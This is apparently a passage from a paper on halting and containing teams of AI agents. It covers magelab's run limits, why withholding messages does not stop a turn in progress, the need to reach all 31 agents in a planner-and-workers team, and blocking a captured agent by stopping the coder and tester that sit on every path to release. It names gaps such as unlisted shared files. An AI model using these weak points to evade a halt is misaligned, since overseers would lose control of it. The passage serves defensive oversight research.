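The mechanism can be simple. In magelab, software by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents act only when the software delivers a task or a message, and the software ends the whole run at a time limit or, if the agents work in rounds, after a set number of rounds. Javed calls limits on rounds brittle because they end a discussion whether or not the agents agree. The complaint is fair if the goal is a correct answer, but an overseer trying to prevent harm doesn't need the agents to agree.

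If the software only withheld new messages, an agent could still finish its current turn, which may include several actions. Stopping the agents also doesn't undo what they have already done.

Stopping a whole team mainly requires access to every agent. One signal to a planner might in theory influence 30 workers, but an overseer would need to be able to halt all 31 agents to stop the team. This is easy when one program runs them all, but it may be impossible when they belong to several companies, where influence could be the overseer's only tool.

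An overseer with access to only some agents can still use the graph to contain a problem. If every path from a captured agent to the release agent passes through the coder or the tester, stopping both of them blocks the captured agent's influence on the release. This works for any weights and for nonlinear agents. It fails if the graph is missing a link, such as a shared file.
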